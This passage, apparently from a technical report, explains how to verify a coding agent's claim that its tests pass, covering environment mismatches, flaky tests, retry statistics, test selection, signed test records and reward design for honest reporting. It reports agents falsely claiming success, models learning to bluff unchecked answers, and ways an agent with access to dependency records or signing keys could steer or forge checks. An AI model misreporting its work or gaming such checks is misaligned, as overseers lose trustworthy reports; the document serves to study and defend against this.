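Network access explains nine of the disagreements that Ding and colleagues found. These came from two tasks in the documentation tool Sphinx, whose tests fetch a page from an outside website. The original runs could reach the page, but the repeated runs were in containers without network access.

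Missing services have a similar effect. Suppose the checker of the example project has a database server, unlike the agent. The six database tests now pass on both versions of the code:

| Run on a machine with a database server | Passed | Failed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1,186 | 2 (A and B) | 12 |
| Final version | 1,186 | 1 (N) | 13 |
| Final version without the last edit | 1,187 | 0 | 13 |

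A checker that compared its own run of the final version with the agent's run of the starting version would credit the agent with seven repairs instead of one. The last row also changes a verdict. Without the last edit, the claim that the whole suite passes is false on the agent's machine, where six tests fail, but true on the checker's, apart from the new skip on B. Listing the tests beforehand doesn't reveal this problem. As *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) points out, pytest's `--collect-only` loads the test files without starting any services, so an environment can pass that step without the services its tests need.

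Files can be missing from the handover. Suppose the agent generates a table of symbols for the parser and saves it in a folder that Git ignores. The parser works on the agent's machine, but anyone who receives only the commit gets a "file not found" error.

The two runs can also disagree because the agent's machine used an old cached build. If part of the parser is written in C, an agent that edits the C code but forgets to recompile it will test the previous version. The checker compiles everything from scratch, so it tests the new version.

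The clock and time zone can make a test fail only at certain hours. Suppose a test checks the parser's interpretation of "today" against the date in Greenwich. On a machine set to Tokyo time, which is nine hours ahead, the test fails every day from midnight until nine in the morning. These predictable failures look random to someone who runs the test only occasionally.

### Finding the cause

In the example, test N passed for the agent but fails for the checker. The checker runs the starting version in its own environment, and N passes, so that environment can run the test. It then runs the final version in a copy of the agent's environment, where N also fails. The disagreement is therefore not caused by a difference between the machines. The agent's pass came from an earlier version of the code.

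If N had passed in the copy, the checker would need to find which difference between the environments causes the failure. It can list the installed packages, settings and services of both environments, then change one difference at a time in the copy until N fails. Undoing that change should make N pass again. If it doesn't, something else has changed or the test is flaky. When the list is long, the checker can change half of the differences at once and keep halving the half that causes the failure. With 64 differences, this takes about six steps if a single difference is responsible.

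| Starting version, checker's environment | Final version, checker's environment | Final version, copy of agent's environment | Likely cause | Verdict if the claim covers this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | fails | The agent's changes, with a stale or misreported run | refuted |
| fails | fails | passes | The checker's environment | undetermined |
| passes | fails | passes | The new code needs something only the agent's environment has | depends on what the project declares |
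| fails | fails | fails | An old failure, an unrepaired bug, or a service missing from both | refuted, unless the claim leaves out old failures |

The second row doesn't apply to a test for the bug, such as A, because A should fail on the starting version everywhere. The checker has to look at why the test failed instead.

The verdict in the third row depends on who departed from the project's instructions. Most projects keep a list of the packages they need. If the agent installed a newer library by hand, used a function from it and didn't update the list, the files it handed over won't work for anyone else, and the claim is refuted. If the agent updated the list but the checker's environment ignores it, the checker is at fault and should install the library and rerun the tests. If the project has no list, the checker can report that the tests pass in one environment and fail in the other,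 and leave the verdict undetermined.

Ding and colleagues show that this mistake can happen in a carefully prepared environment. For 11 tasks in the programming language Go, they set up an offline package store modelled on the one in Du and colleagues' training system. It held only the packages that the developers' own solutions needed, and those solutions all passed. Of 15 agent solutions that the benchmark had accepted, 6 failed because they required package versions that the store lacked. All 6 passed when those versions were added. The researchers had picked tasks where such failures were likely, so 6 in 15 isn't a typical rate. In a broader sample of 59 accepted Go solutions, switching off the network caused no failures, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of nearly 5%.

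Sometimes no one finds the cause of a disagreement. The seven unexplained disagreements all came from one Django task. Ding and colleagues ran those evaluations 42 times on each of two machines, using the same stored environment and the same patches. Every run passed on the first machine and failed with database errors on the second. A checker with only one of these machines would have seen consistent results and had no reason to doubt them. When two environments both fit the project's instructions but give different results, the verdict should stay undetermined until someone finds the difference between them.

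Many services delete the agent's environment when the job ends. The checker can then build a new one from the project's documentation. If the starting version passes there and the final version repeatedly fails, that refutes the claim for the environment the project describes, even if the tests passed on the agent's machine.

### What containers and pinned dependencies fix

A container starts from an image, a stored copy of a file system with its installed programs. If the agent and the checker start from the same image, they have the same packages and time-zone setting. Many projects also pin their dependencies, recording the exact version of each package instead of accepting the newest.

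Containers and pinned versions don't make two machines identical. A container uses the processors, memory, clock and operating-system kernel of the machine it runs on, and an outside website or database may still fail to respond. The checker also can't download a pinned version from a server that has deleted it.

Projects usually store a Dockerfile, a text file of instructions for building an image, rather than the image itself. Each build may download a base system and dozens of packages, so the same Dockerfile can produce a different image next year or fail to build.

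In *RELAY*, Nourry and Higo (2026) measured how often such rebuilding fails. They tried to rebuild 14,159 cases from OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for crashes in open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. Every case had built successfully when the service reported the crash. They used the exact source code from that time and software that repairs some common problems, but in 69.7% of cases they couldn't complete the rebuild and confirm the result.

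This figure overstates permanent decay, because it includes faults in the researchers' own infrastructure and problems that went away. Of the 2,451 failed cases they worked on, 286 later built without any repair. Older cases were not consistently harder to restore than newer ones from the same project, which suggests that builds break when a particular outside resource changes rather than decaying steadily. The projects are also unusually hard to build, so the rate for an ordinary Python project may be much lower. Still, keeping the source code unchanged clearly wasn't enough to preserve these builds. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) draws the same conclusion about F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps that records its build environments too imprecisely to prevent decay.

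Rebuilding an image can also change test results without any visible failure. When Ding and colleagues switched from their stored images to newly built ones for the same tasks, 16 of the 1,929 results changed. Eight of these, all for the astronomy package Astropy, failed in every run with the old images and passed in every run with the new ones. The two sets of images contained different versions of pytest, but the researchers didn't test whether that was the reason.

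Keeping the finished image is therefore safer than relying on its recipe. Whoever makes the image should also test it from scratch. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* compared systems that set up environments automatically. Claude Code produced 22 Dockerfiles that didn't build, and Repo2Run produced 33. The paper's own system, Graph2Env, produced only one, because it accepts an environment only after repeating the whole set-up in a fresh container. Cuadron and Gupta go further for their benchmark by sealing each series of tasks in an offline image with fixed packages, and releasing it only if the developers' own changes pass every hidden test there.

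A sealed image has its own drawback, since users don't run the program in it. All 193 projects in *RepoRescue* would pass a check in their old environment, but none would pass on a current machine. The old environment is right for a benchmark because it keeps the scores comparable, but if people still use the project, it is better for the checker to use the environment that the developers currently support.

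### Tests that fail by chance

Timing is a common reason for flaky results. Suppose a test starts a background task, waits a tenth of a second and then looks for the output. It passes when the machine is idle and fails when the task takes a little longer.

Test results can also depend on the order in which the tests run. If one test creates a file that another test reads, the second passes only when it runs after the first. A test may also change a setting and not restore it, which can affect later tests. These failures can look random when a runner shuffles the tests or runs them in parallel. In a fixed order they are repeatable, but the agent and the checker can still get different results if they run different sets of tests. In the example, the agent ran only the parser folder while the checker ran the whole suite, so a test in another folder could have left a setting changed before the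 parser tests began.

Test results can vary randomly even if nobody intended them to. By design, Python changes the internal order of some collections each time it starts, so a test that compares the printed form of a set of words may pass in one run and fail in the next.

These causes have long been familiar. Kim and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Luo and colleagues examined 201 repairs to flaky tests in 51 projects and traced most of the flakiness to waiting for background work, operations that run at the same time, and test order. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) quotes two older figures from Google, 1.5% and 16%, without making clear what each counts. The 1.5% is probably the share of test runs with a flaky result, and the 16% the share of tests that are ever flaky. The paper also cites a study of the testing service Travis CI in which developers restarted 1.72% of all builds,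 and nearly half of the restarted builds then succeeded.

The newer *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* covers nearly 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects. Developers had rerun 52,610 of them for reasons other than a missing approval, and about two-thirds of these builds changed their result. The share among all builds is far lower, because developers mostly rerun builds they have doubts about. The known cases make up 0.7% of the total, which is a minimum because nobody reran most of the others. Flaky tests caused 65% of the unstable failures, network problems 15.8%, and trouble fetching packages 6.3%, so a result that changes on a rerun doesn't always come from a flaky test.

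Kim and colleagues ran the Qiskit tests 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. Between 0 and 0.17% of the tests in a release were flaky, and 62 of about 27,000 different tests were flaky in at least one release. Half of these 62 failed in fewer than about one run in 1,000, but 13 failed in more than a tenth of runs, so most of the flaky failures a developer sees will come from a few tests. The true number of flaky tests is probably higher, because the researchers always ran the tests in the same order and so couldn't find tests whose results depend on the order.

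Tests in agent benchmarks seem fairly stable, partly because benchmark builders remove the unstable ones. *BeyondSWE* (2026), for instance, runs the relevant tests five times in each environment and discards tasks with flaky results. Five runs will usually expose a test that fails 30% of the time, but they have less than a 10% chance of exposing one that fails 2% of the time. Ding and colleagues found only 2 unstable evaluations among 1,929, both from the same Sphinx task, but their sample covers just three projects. Someone checking an agent's work on a project whose tests haven't been screened should expect more unstable results.

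### What a single retry hides

Suppose that 12 of the tests in the example project are flaky, each fails in 2% of runs, and their failures are independent. The chance that all 12 pass is 0.98^12, or 78.5%. The other 21.5% of runs show at least one failure even though the code is sound, so a checker that counted every failure would wrongly refute more than one in five honest reports.

The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test and count the failure only if it repeats. A test that fails 2% of the time fails twice in a row 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). The chance that at least one of the 12 tests does so is about 0.5%.

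But the retry rule also hides real faults. Suppose the agent's last edit introduces a fault that makes N fail in 30% of runs. A single run would show the fault 30% of the time, but with the retry rule, the checker reports it only if N fails twice, which happens 9% of the time. More retries make this worse. If a pass on any of three retries clears the test, the checker reports the fault less than 1% of the time.

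Studies of flaky tests can make the same mistake. To label failures for training its detector, the GitHub Actions study counted a failure as flaky if any of up to ten reruns passed. This rule is reasonable for finding unstable results, and 99% of the flaky jobs in a preliminary analysis passed within five reruns. But a passing rerun doesn't show that the code was sound, because the rule would almost always count the intermittent fault in N as flakiness.

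The 0.5% figure also holds only if failures are independent. A test that fails because the machine is overloaded may well fail again a second later. Kim and colleagues warn that their own calculations also assume independent runs, although shared hardware can make failures cluster. Waiting before a retry, or using another machine, reduces the problem.

### Comparing failure rates

A passing retry shows only that a test can pass. To learn whether the agent's changes made the test less reliable, the checker has to compare how often the test fails on the starting version of the code and on the final one.

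The checker can run the suite five times on the final version and list every test that fails at least once but passed on the starting version. A test that fails in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of appearing on this list. The checker then runs each listed test 30 times on each version, alternating between versions so that a busy period on the machine affects both equally.

If the agent's changes made no difference to a test, each failure is equally likely to occur on either version. Fisher's exact test uses this to calculate how often so many of the failures would occur on the final version by chance alone.

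| Failures in 30 runs, starting version | Failures in 30 runs, final version | Probability of at least this many on the final version by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 9 | 50% |

A sensible limit is 5%. If N never fails on the starting version, it must then fail at least five times on the final version to count as a regression. With a true failure rate of 30%, it will do so 97% of the time. Allowing for the chance that N never gets onto the list, the policy finds the fault in about 81% of cases, compared with 9% for the single retry. The 12 tests that fail 2% of the time on both versions will hardly ever reach the limit. When many tests are on the list, though, one may reach it by luck, so the checker should repeat the comparison for any test that does.

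A clear increase in the failure rate from the starting version to the final version refutes the claim, even though the test sometimes passes and the agent may have seen it pass. If the rates are similar, as in the last row, the test was already unreliable, and the checker should name it in the report without counting it against the agent. One or two failures on the final version and none on the starting version leave the verdict undetermined. Thirty runs of each version will usually not reveal a small increase, such as a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 5%.

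If a listed test passes every time on its own, the cause may be another test that runs before it. The checker then has to rerun the whole test folder in the original order, on both versions.

Ding and colleagues describe a case in which the comparison prevented them from wrongly blaming a missing network for a crash. They were testing whether accepted solutions still pass without a network. Two solutions for Teleport, a program that controls access to servers, each crashed in one of three such runs. The developers' own solution had crashed in the same way in one of its three runs with all the packages it needed, so the crash could happen without the network restriction.

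Test A always fails on the starting version, so the checker has no earlier pass rate to compare with and can only run the test repeatedly on the final version. If it passes 30 times in a row, its true failure rate is probably below 10%. The checker would need about 3,300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure from a test that fails as rarely as the median flaky test in Qiskit.

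## What does a rerun cost, and what can replace a full one?

At 2 seconds a test, the full suite in the example project takes 40 minutes and the parser folder takes 3. Someone checking a single report has time to run either. But for 10,000 rollouts on the same task, the full suite takes about 6,667 machine-hours and the parser folder 500, so a company that trains agents has good reason to look for a check that uses less machine time than a full run.

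Many projects have faster tests. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, a run of 1,445 tests took 284 seconds, or about a fifth of a second per test. At that speed, the example suite would finish in 4 minutes. Tests that start a server or a web browser can take far longer than 2 seconds, so timing a project's suite helps in deciding whether to avoid running it.

### Start-up, storage and waiting

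The checker also has to start a fresh container for each run. Suppose this takes 2 minutes, a machine costs 10 cents an hour, and 500 machines are available.

| | Full suite | Parser folder |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests once | 40 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Starting the container | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10,000 rollouts | 7,000 machine-hours | 833 machine-hours |
| Price of 10,000 rollouts | $700 | $83 |
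| Time until all results are in | 14 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Start-up adds 5% to the cost of running the full suite but two-thirds to the cost of running only the parser folder. When the tests take only a few minutes, a faster start can save more than running fewer tests. The table assumes one run per rollout, so running the suite five times to look for flaky tests would multiply the testing time by five. The starting version of the code needs only one set of runs, because every rollout begins from it.

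Rollouts take little storage if the checker saves only what differs between them. All 10,000 rollouts can share one copy of a 3-gigabyte image, and each adds its changed files, log and list of results, usually a few megabytes at most. Saving a full copy of every container would instead take 30 terabytes.

For a single report, the full run costs 7 cents, so the wait matters more than the price. Splitting the suite across 20 machines shortens the wait from 42 minutes to 4, but raises total machine time from 42 minutes to 80, because each machine has to start its own container. Waiting can also be expensive in training, because the processors that run the model cost much more per hour than an ordinary machine and may stand idle until the rewards arrive.

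Google ran into these limits with human developers. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that carried out 150 million test runs a day while developers submitted a change every second on average. Google had once tried to test each change separately, but the number of machines needed grew with the number of changes multiplied by the number of tests, and both kept rising. Google therefore began testing changes in batches, typically every 45 minutes at busy times, and delays sometimes reached 9 hours.

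### Running only the tests a change can affect

A change to the parser can't affect a test that never uses the parser, so regression test selection skips that test. The checker records which files each test depends on, finds the files that changed, and runs only the tests that depend on at least one of them. The other tests keep their results from the starting version.

Ekstazi, a tool for Java projects, makes the record by watching which files each test uses while it runs. For the example project, part of such a record might look like this, if the agent changed `parser.py` and then `tokens.py`:

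| Test | Files it uses | Run again? |
|---|---|---|
| A | `parser.py` | yes |
| N | `parser.py`, `tokens.py` | yes |
| A test of printed reports | `report.py`, `tokens.py` | yes |
| A database test | `database.py` | no |

The test of printed reports is outside the parser folder, so the agent's own run would have missed any breakage in those reports. If 300 of the 1,200 tests use a changed file, running only those takes 10 minutes. Including start-up, 10,000 such checks take 2,000 machine-hours, compared with 7,000 for full reruns. The time saved depends on how many tests use the changed files, and there is none if the agent edits a file that every test uses.

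In an evaluation on 615 versions of 32 open-source projects, Ekstazi reduced total testing time by 32% on average and by 54% for the projects with longer-running tests. Vasic, Parvez and colleagues (2017) adapted it to Microsoft's .NET platform in *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET*. Their version saved 43.7% on open-source projects and 65.3% on a Microsoft project whose build system already skipped some unnecessary tests.

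Test selection is safe if it picks every test whose result the change could alter. A checker can then confirm a claim about the whole suite by running only those tests. This works only if the record of what each test depends on is complete, and if tests give the same result when nothing they depend on has changed.

Records of which files each test depends on are often incomplete. A tool that tracks Python files may miss that a test also reads a data file, a setting or a reply from a server. If a test starts a second program in another language, the tool may fail to track it, and Milicevic and Gligoric note that existing tools of this kind supported only projects written in a single language. The record also omits files created after the checker made it. If the agent adds a `conftest.py` that changes how pytest runs a folder, no test will have a recorded dependency on it.

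Some tools analyze the code without running it, so they can miss a dependency when the file to load is chosen at runtime. Tracking functions rather than files selects fewer tests, but it can miss a change to a default value set outside any function. Ekstazi tracks whole files and selects more tests than earlier methods, yet it takes less time overall, presumably because its record takes less time to make.

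Skipping some tests can also change the results of others that depend on run order. Flaky tests are another problem, because a pass carried over from an earlier run may have been luck.

A sensible policy is to run the full suite whenever the agent has changed a configuration file, a package list or shared test code, or added a file that the test runner loads automatically. The checker should make the dependency record itself, in its own environment, because an agent that can edit the record can decide which tests the checker skips.

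The choice of which files to track can make selection useless. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) applied an Ekstazi-style selector to 48 updates of trained machine-learning modules. The training code was identical before and after each update, so a selector that tracked source code chose no tests and accepted every update, including the half that should have been rejected. The trained model file changed every time, so a selector that tracked it chose every test. Researchers are still extending the method to other settings, including Python projects in *Names Are All You Need* (2026).

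### Running the tests most likely to fail

Even a complete dependency record can leave too many tests to run. Google's central testing service started in 2009 and used dependencies to limit how many tests it ran. By 2012 it was running short of machines, according to *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025).

Most of the selected tests had little chance of failing. Memon and colleagues examined about 5.6 million test targets, which are tests or groups of tests that Google runs as a unit. Of these, 91.3% passed at least once and never failed, and only 1.23% changed between passing and failing for reasons other than flakiness. Targets more than ten dependency steps away from the changed code hardly ever broke.

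Companies therefore began to train models on past results to predict which tests a change would break. Facebook was using such a system by 2018. It halved the cost of testing changes while still reporting over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second percentage is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one reported failure is enough to expose it. A checker using this system would rarely overlook a faulty change, but could miss up to one in twenty individual test failures.

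Kondareddy and colleagues describe a newer model at Google that ranks targets by how likely they are to have just broken. It uses simple facts such as how often a target failed recently, how many lines changed, and how many dependency steps separate the target from the changed files. Running the top 25% of targets caught 85% of the changes that broke something, compared with 56% for a random 25%. The median time to detect a break fell from 107 minutes to 37.

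Google still runs the complete test cycles, which can catch the 15% of breaking changes that the smaller runs miss, and doesn't use these predictions to declare a change sound. The smaller runs use the same machines as the full cycles, so they help by detecting breakages earlier, not by reducing total machine use. The 25% is a share of targets, not of machine time, so the time saved would be smaller if the chosen tests were slower than average.

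The model gives each target a score between 0 and 1, but Kondareddy and colleagues warn that these scores are not probabilities. If test N scored 0.02, a checker could not conclude that it had a 2% chance of failing. Google uses the scores only to rank the targets, then runs as many from the top as its budget allows.

A small project has far less data to learn from than the Google study, which covered three months and about 20,000 changes that broke something. The simplest alternative is to choose the tests that have failed most often, which works fairly well for such a simple method. But *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) points out that this method can't identify tests that newly fail. N is such a test, since it passed until the agent's last edit.

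Information about a change can help a checker choose which tests to rerun. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) treats each commit as a document and the names of the changed files as its words. The model can learn, for instance, that certain tests tend to fail after changes to `tokens.py`, without language-specific code analysis. A model trained on developers' changes may still rank tests badly for a coding agent, which can make different mistakes. Before relying on such a model, a checker should compare the tests it selects with the results of some full runs on the agent's own changes.

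### Why a random sample misses a single regression

A random sample needs no model or dependency record. The checker could run 120 of the 1,200 tests in 4 minutes, saving 90% of the testing time, but would have only a 10% chance of including N and catching the regression. Running the parser folder instead takes a minute less and always includes N.

A sample works better when a change breaks many tests.

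| Number of regressions in the suite | Chance that 120 random tests include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 28 | 95% |

This probably explains why Google's random 25% did as well as 56%. If a change breaks three targets, a random quarter of the targets includes at least one of them about 58% of the time. If it breaks only one, the chance is 25%.

To find a single regression with 95% certainty, the checker would have to run 95% of the suite, or 1,140 tests. A sample in which every test passes is also weak evidence that the rest would pass. If 28 tests in the suite failed, a sample of 120 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

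A few randomly chosen tests are a useful addition to a selection made by other means, because an agent can't know in advance which ones the checker will run. They can also reveal a gap in the dependency record, if the result changes for a test that the record lists as unaffected.

### Stopping at the first confirmed failure

Since a single genuine failure refutes the claim, the checker can save time by running the tests most likely to fail first. In the example, the checker would start with A and B, then run the rest of the parser folder, then other tests that use a changed file, and finally everything else.

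If the checker runs the parser tests in random order, it will reach N after about a minute and a half on average. To confirm that the failure is a regression, it then runs N 30 times on each version, which takes another 2 minutes. The checker can therefore refute the claim in about three and a half minutes of testing instead of 40.

Many test runners can stop at the first failure, but a checker shouldn't use this option without a list of failures that existed before the agent started. In the example, a run that began with the database tests would stop immediately at one of these failures. The script should continue past failures on the list unless the claim covers them.

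Google requires stronger evidence before its system automatically undoes a change. The change must appear to have broken at least ten targets, because the program that traces failures to changes sometimes identifies the wrong one. A manual review of more than 250 changes that the system had undone found that 5 had been wrongly identified. Checking one agent's work is easier because the checker is testing a known change and can rerun the tests on the versions before and after it.

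Early stopping saves no time when the report is true, because the checker must run every covered test to confirm it. If a third of reports were false and each took three and a half minutes to refute, testing would average about 28 minutes per report. If 80% were false, as can happen when an agent in training is still poor at a task, the average would be about 11 minutes.

A run that stops early also gives the checker less information. It shows that N broke but not whether anything else did, so a developer who repairs N may find another failure in the next run. It can be worth finishing at least the tests for the task and those that use the changed files before sending the work back.

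### Results from the checker's own system

The checker doesn't need to rerun the suite if it already has results for the final version of the files. It can get them by having the agent run tests through a service the checker controls. The service copies the files into a separate container, runs the suite and stores the results with a digest of the files. When the agent hands over its work, the checker computes the digest of the final version. If the two digests match, the checker can use the stored results.

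In the example, the agent's last edit would change the digest, so the checker would know that the stored result was out of date. Checking the digest is about as strong as a new run, as long as the agent had no access to the container or the stored results. However, it doesn't give the checker a second chance to notice a flaky test.

A test result depends on more than the files, so the stored record must also identify the other things that determine it. Google's slides on its testing service describe a database that identifies each run by the combination of test, settings and change. A pass under one group of settings therefore can't replace a run under another. The checker should also store the identity of the container image.

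Stored intermediate results can preserve a mistake. Google's build system saves the output of each step and reuses it to avoid repeating work. Kondareddy and colleagues describe a faulty compiler that occasionally produces a bad file without reporting an error. The system saves the file, and every later build that uses it fails in the same way. The build may succeed again once the saved copy expires or another data centre does the work. Five repeated failures could therefore all come from one bad file, so a checker who doubts a result should rerun the tests at least once without any saved output.

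### Continuous integration on the exact commit

If the project's continuous-integration service already tests every change, looking up the result takes seconds and uses almost no extra resources. The checker then has to trust the service and the configuration that selects the tests, and trust that the result is for the agent's files.

For a pull request, GitHub normally tests the code that would result from merging the change into the main branch, rather than the agent's commit alone. Developers often care most about the merged code, but a failure can come from someone else's recent work. A later change to the main branch can also make an old pass irrelevant.

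Google's batches have a similar effect. Memon and colleagues give an example in which five of 16 consecutive changes affect the same test, but Google runs it only once, after the sixteenth change. A pass then shows that the test works with all 16 changes in place, but not that it worked after the second change, because a later one may have repaired what the second broke.

Before accepting a green mark, the checker should compare the tested commit with the one under review and confirm that the agent didn't change the service's configuration. It should also read the individual results, because a skip such as the one on B doesn't turn the mark red.

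### Signed test records

A signed record lets someone who didn't run the tests rely on a result from someone who did. The signer attaches a digital signature made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since.

in-toto is a project that defines formats for signed statements about how people produced a piece of software. Each statement identifies its subject, usually by digest, and then gives information of a stated type. One of these types is for test results, with fields for the overall result, the configuration, a web link, and lists of tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. A record for the example project could contain the following:

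| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | digest of the final version |
| Result | failed |
| Configuration | the settings and test command, with digests |
| Link | page with the full log |
| Passed tests | 1,180 names |
| Tests with warnings | none |
| Failed tests | 7 names |

The in-toto format has no list for skipped tests, so the 13 skipped tests in the example, including B, would be absent from all three of its lists. A reader could discover that they were missing only by comparing the listed names with the 1,200 that the suite should contain.

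A valid signature does not prove that the tests ran, because anyone who holds the key can sign a false record. The agent must therefore not have access to the key. If it does, the signed record is no better evidence than the agent's statement that all tests pass. The checker also has to trust the signer's machines and procedures, and the record may contain little information about them. Tekton's *In-toto attestation formatter*, part of the documentation for a system that automates software builds, describes an early version that identifies the finished product by digest but omits whether the build was isolated and repeatable.

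Some records give only the conclusion of a check. SLSA, a project that defines security levels for building software, has a format called a *verification summary*, which records that someone verified a product at a particular level. Users who trust that verifier can use the summary to decide whether to accept the product, but a checker who wants to know whether N tests passed needs the full test record.

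For any stored result, Jarmak separates whether the checking program ran properly on the intended files from whether its results distinguish acceptable work from unacceptable work. Digests and signatures help show that the program ran properly on those files, but a signed pass doesn't make up for a missing test.

### Predicting results without running tests

A language model can also read the changes and predict whether the tests will pass. It might detect the skip on B, and perhaps the mistake that broke N. This could take only seconds and works even when the tests can't run on the available machine.

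The usual measure of accuracy makes such predictions look better than they are. A program that predicted no change for any test would be right about 1,197 of the 1,200 tests in the example, or 99.75%, but wrong about A, B and N, the only three that matter here. A useful evaluation therefore has to count both the changed results the model predicts correctly and the predicted changes that don't happen.

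A careful model can also be slow. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that judges whether programming tasks and their tests are good enough for training. It reads files and runs commands before giving a judgement, which took an average of 24 to 37 turns, depending on the set-up. The team used majority votes of three or five judgements. Judging a task differs from predicting a test result, but a model that investigates this thoroughly could take longer than the 3 minutes for the parser folder.

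Predictions are also easier to manipulate than test results. A misleading comment in the code, for example, could change a model's prediction but not the result of running N. *The Verification Horizon* says that model judges use little enough compute for large-scale training and capture what a user wants better than tests do, but warns that a stronger model can learn to exploit them.

The checker therefore shouldn't mark a claim as confirmed or refuted based only on a prediction. If the model predicts that N will fail, the checker can run N in 2 seconds to find out.

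### Cost and strength compared

The table lists the methods roughly from strongest to weakest, with the time each takes to check one report in the example project. If the checker runs tests, the time includes 2 minutes for start-up.

| Method | Extra cost | What the checker has to trust | Can it confirm the whole-suite claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | 42 minutes | its own environment | yes |
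| Likely failures first | about 6 minutes if N is the first new failure, 42 if nothing fails | its own environment | yes, if it runs to the end |
| Stored result from the checker's own system | seconds | its own environment, the stored record and the digest | yes |
| Continuous integration on the exact commit | seconds | the service and its configuration | yes, if it ran every test |
| Tests that use a changed file | 12 minutes | the dependency record and the old results | yes, if the record is complete |
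| Signed record from someone else | seconds | the signer, its environment and its control of the key | yes, if the record covers every test |
| Random sample of 120 tests | 6 minutes | that any damage is widespread | no |
| Predicted results | seconds to minutes | the model | no |

The order in the middle of this ranking depends on the project. A signed record from a careful independent tester may be better evidence than a result from a continuous-integration service whose configuration the agent can edit. Dependency selection is strong for a program in one language with few outside services, and much weaker for one that combines several languages and reads many data files.

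A checker should look for a trustworthy result on the exact final version before running anything. If there isn't one, it can start with the tests most likely to fail, using predictions or past results only to decide the order, and stop if it confirms a regression. If nothing fails, running the tests that use a changed file is usually enough while the agent is still working. When the user is about to accept the change, a result on every test is worth 40 more minutes of machine time.

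## How is the result of a rerun used to train agents?

A rerun can supply two rewards, one for making the tests pass and one for reporting truthfully whether they do. Published training systems mostly reward only passing tests. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that gets full marks only if every test for the bug and every older test passes, with partial credit for passing some of them. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding agent with a simpler rule. The agent makes eight attempts at each task. An attempt earns 0 if any of the task's tests fails and 1 if they all pass, or somewhat less than 1 if they all pass but the attempt was too long. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for the eight attempts, then makes the text of better-than-average attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely. This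 text includes the agent's closing message, but what the message says does not affect the reward.

### The four cases

An attempt can end in four ways, since the tests either pass or fail and the agent reports either a pass or a failure. The table gives the reward for each outcome under three schemes. The simplest gives 1 if the tests pass. The second also subtracts 4 if the rerun contradicts the report, and the third further adds 1 if the report is accurate.

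| Tests | Agent's report | Passing tests only | With the penalty | With penalty and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | "All tests pass" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| pass | "Some tests fail" | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| fail | "I could not make them pass" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| fail | "All tests pass" | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the tests pass in 4 of an agent's 10 attempts, and each pass scores 1 point. If only passing tests count, an agent that reports honestly gets 4 points, and so does one that writes "all tests pass" every time, so training doesn't favor the honest agent. With the penalty of 4 points for each false report, the honest agent still gets 4 points and the other gets −20. Adding the bonus of 1 point for each accurate report brings their scores to 14 and −16.

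FrogNano often sounds confident in its closing messages even when it has failed, as one would expect from a reward that ignores those messages. Kim and colleagues searched the messages for confident wording and found it in 65.1% of failed attempts, only 7 percentage points less than in successful attempts at the same tasks. Not all of these messages claimed that tests passed, but a reader could infer very little about the result from their tone.

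An honest admission can receive a lower reward than a false claim if a person or a model grades the work by reading the report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that such graders may prefer a report of complete work to one that discloses gaps, although it did not test this. It notes that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

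The same paper describes a problem that applies even to accurate graders. If the work takes little effort during training, a model may always do what it reports, and no one can tell from the rewards whether it learned to do the work or only to report it. An agent trained on suites that finish in seconds could behave differently on the 40-minute suite in the example project, so some training tasks should have slow tests.

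In theory, rewarding accuracy is enough to make honesty the best strategy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who earns a reward for every decision that a video review confirms. The referee can't know the truth for certain, so the best strategy is always to announce the decision that seems most likely to be correct. The argument assumes that the review never makes mistakes and covers every decision.

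Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested what happens when one answer is rewarded without being checked. In one experiment, a model read a Python function and could either call it correct, which always earned a fixed reward b, or call it buggy and supply an input on which it failed, which earned r if a test confirmed the failure. When the function is buggy, falsely calling it correct still earns b, while an honest attempt earns r only if the input makes the function fail. If that happens with probability p, honesty earns more on average when p × r is greater than b. One of their models found a failing input 73.5% of the time, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

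Across seven set-ups, no run with p × r above b ended with the model bluffing nearly every time. When p × r was 5% below b, both code models ended up bluffing nearly every time. On a related logic task, a simple classifier could still tell true from false answers using the internal activity of models that had learned to bluff, so training had changed their answers without removing the information about which were true.

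Rewarding the honest answer too much also did harm. When p × r was three times b, the two code models called about half of the correct functions buggy. These were small models giving one-word verdicts on programs, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to coding agents, but an agent that earned a large bonus for admitting failure might likewise report failures that had not happened. The admissions of failure in *AgentSWE* were reliable, but that might change if they earned a large bonus. The table therefore gives the same bonus for both kinds of accurate report, so passing the tests is always worth 1 more than failing them.

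### How agents can avoid the penalty

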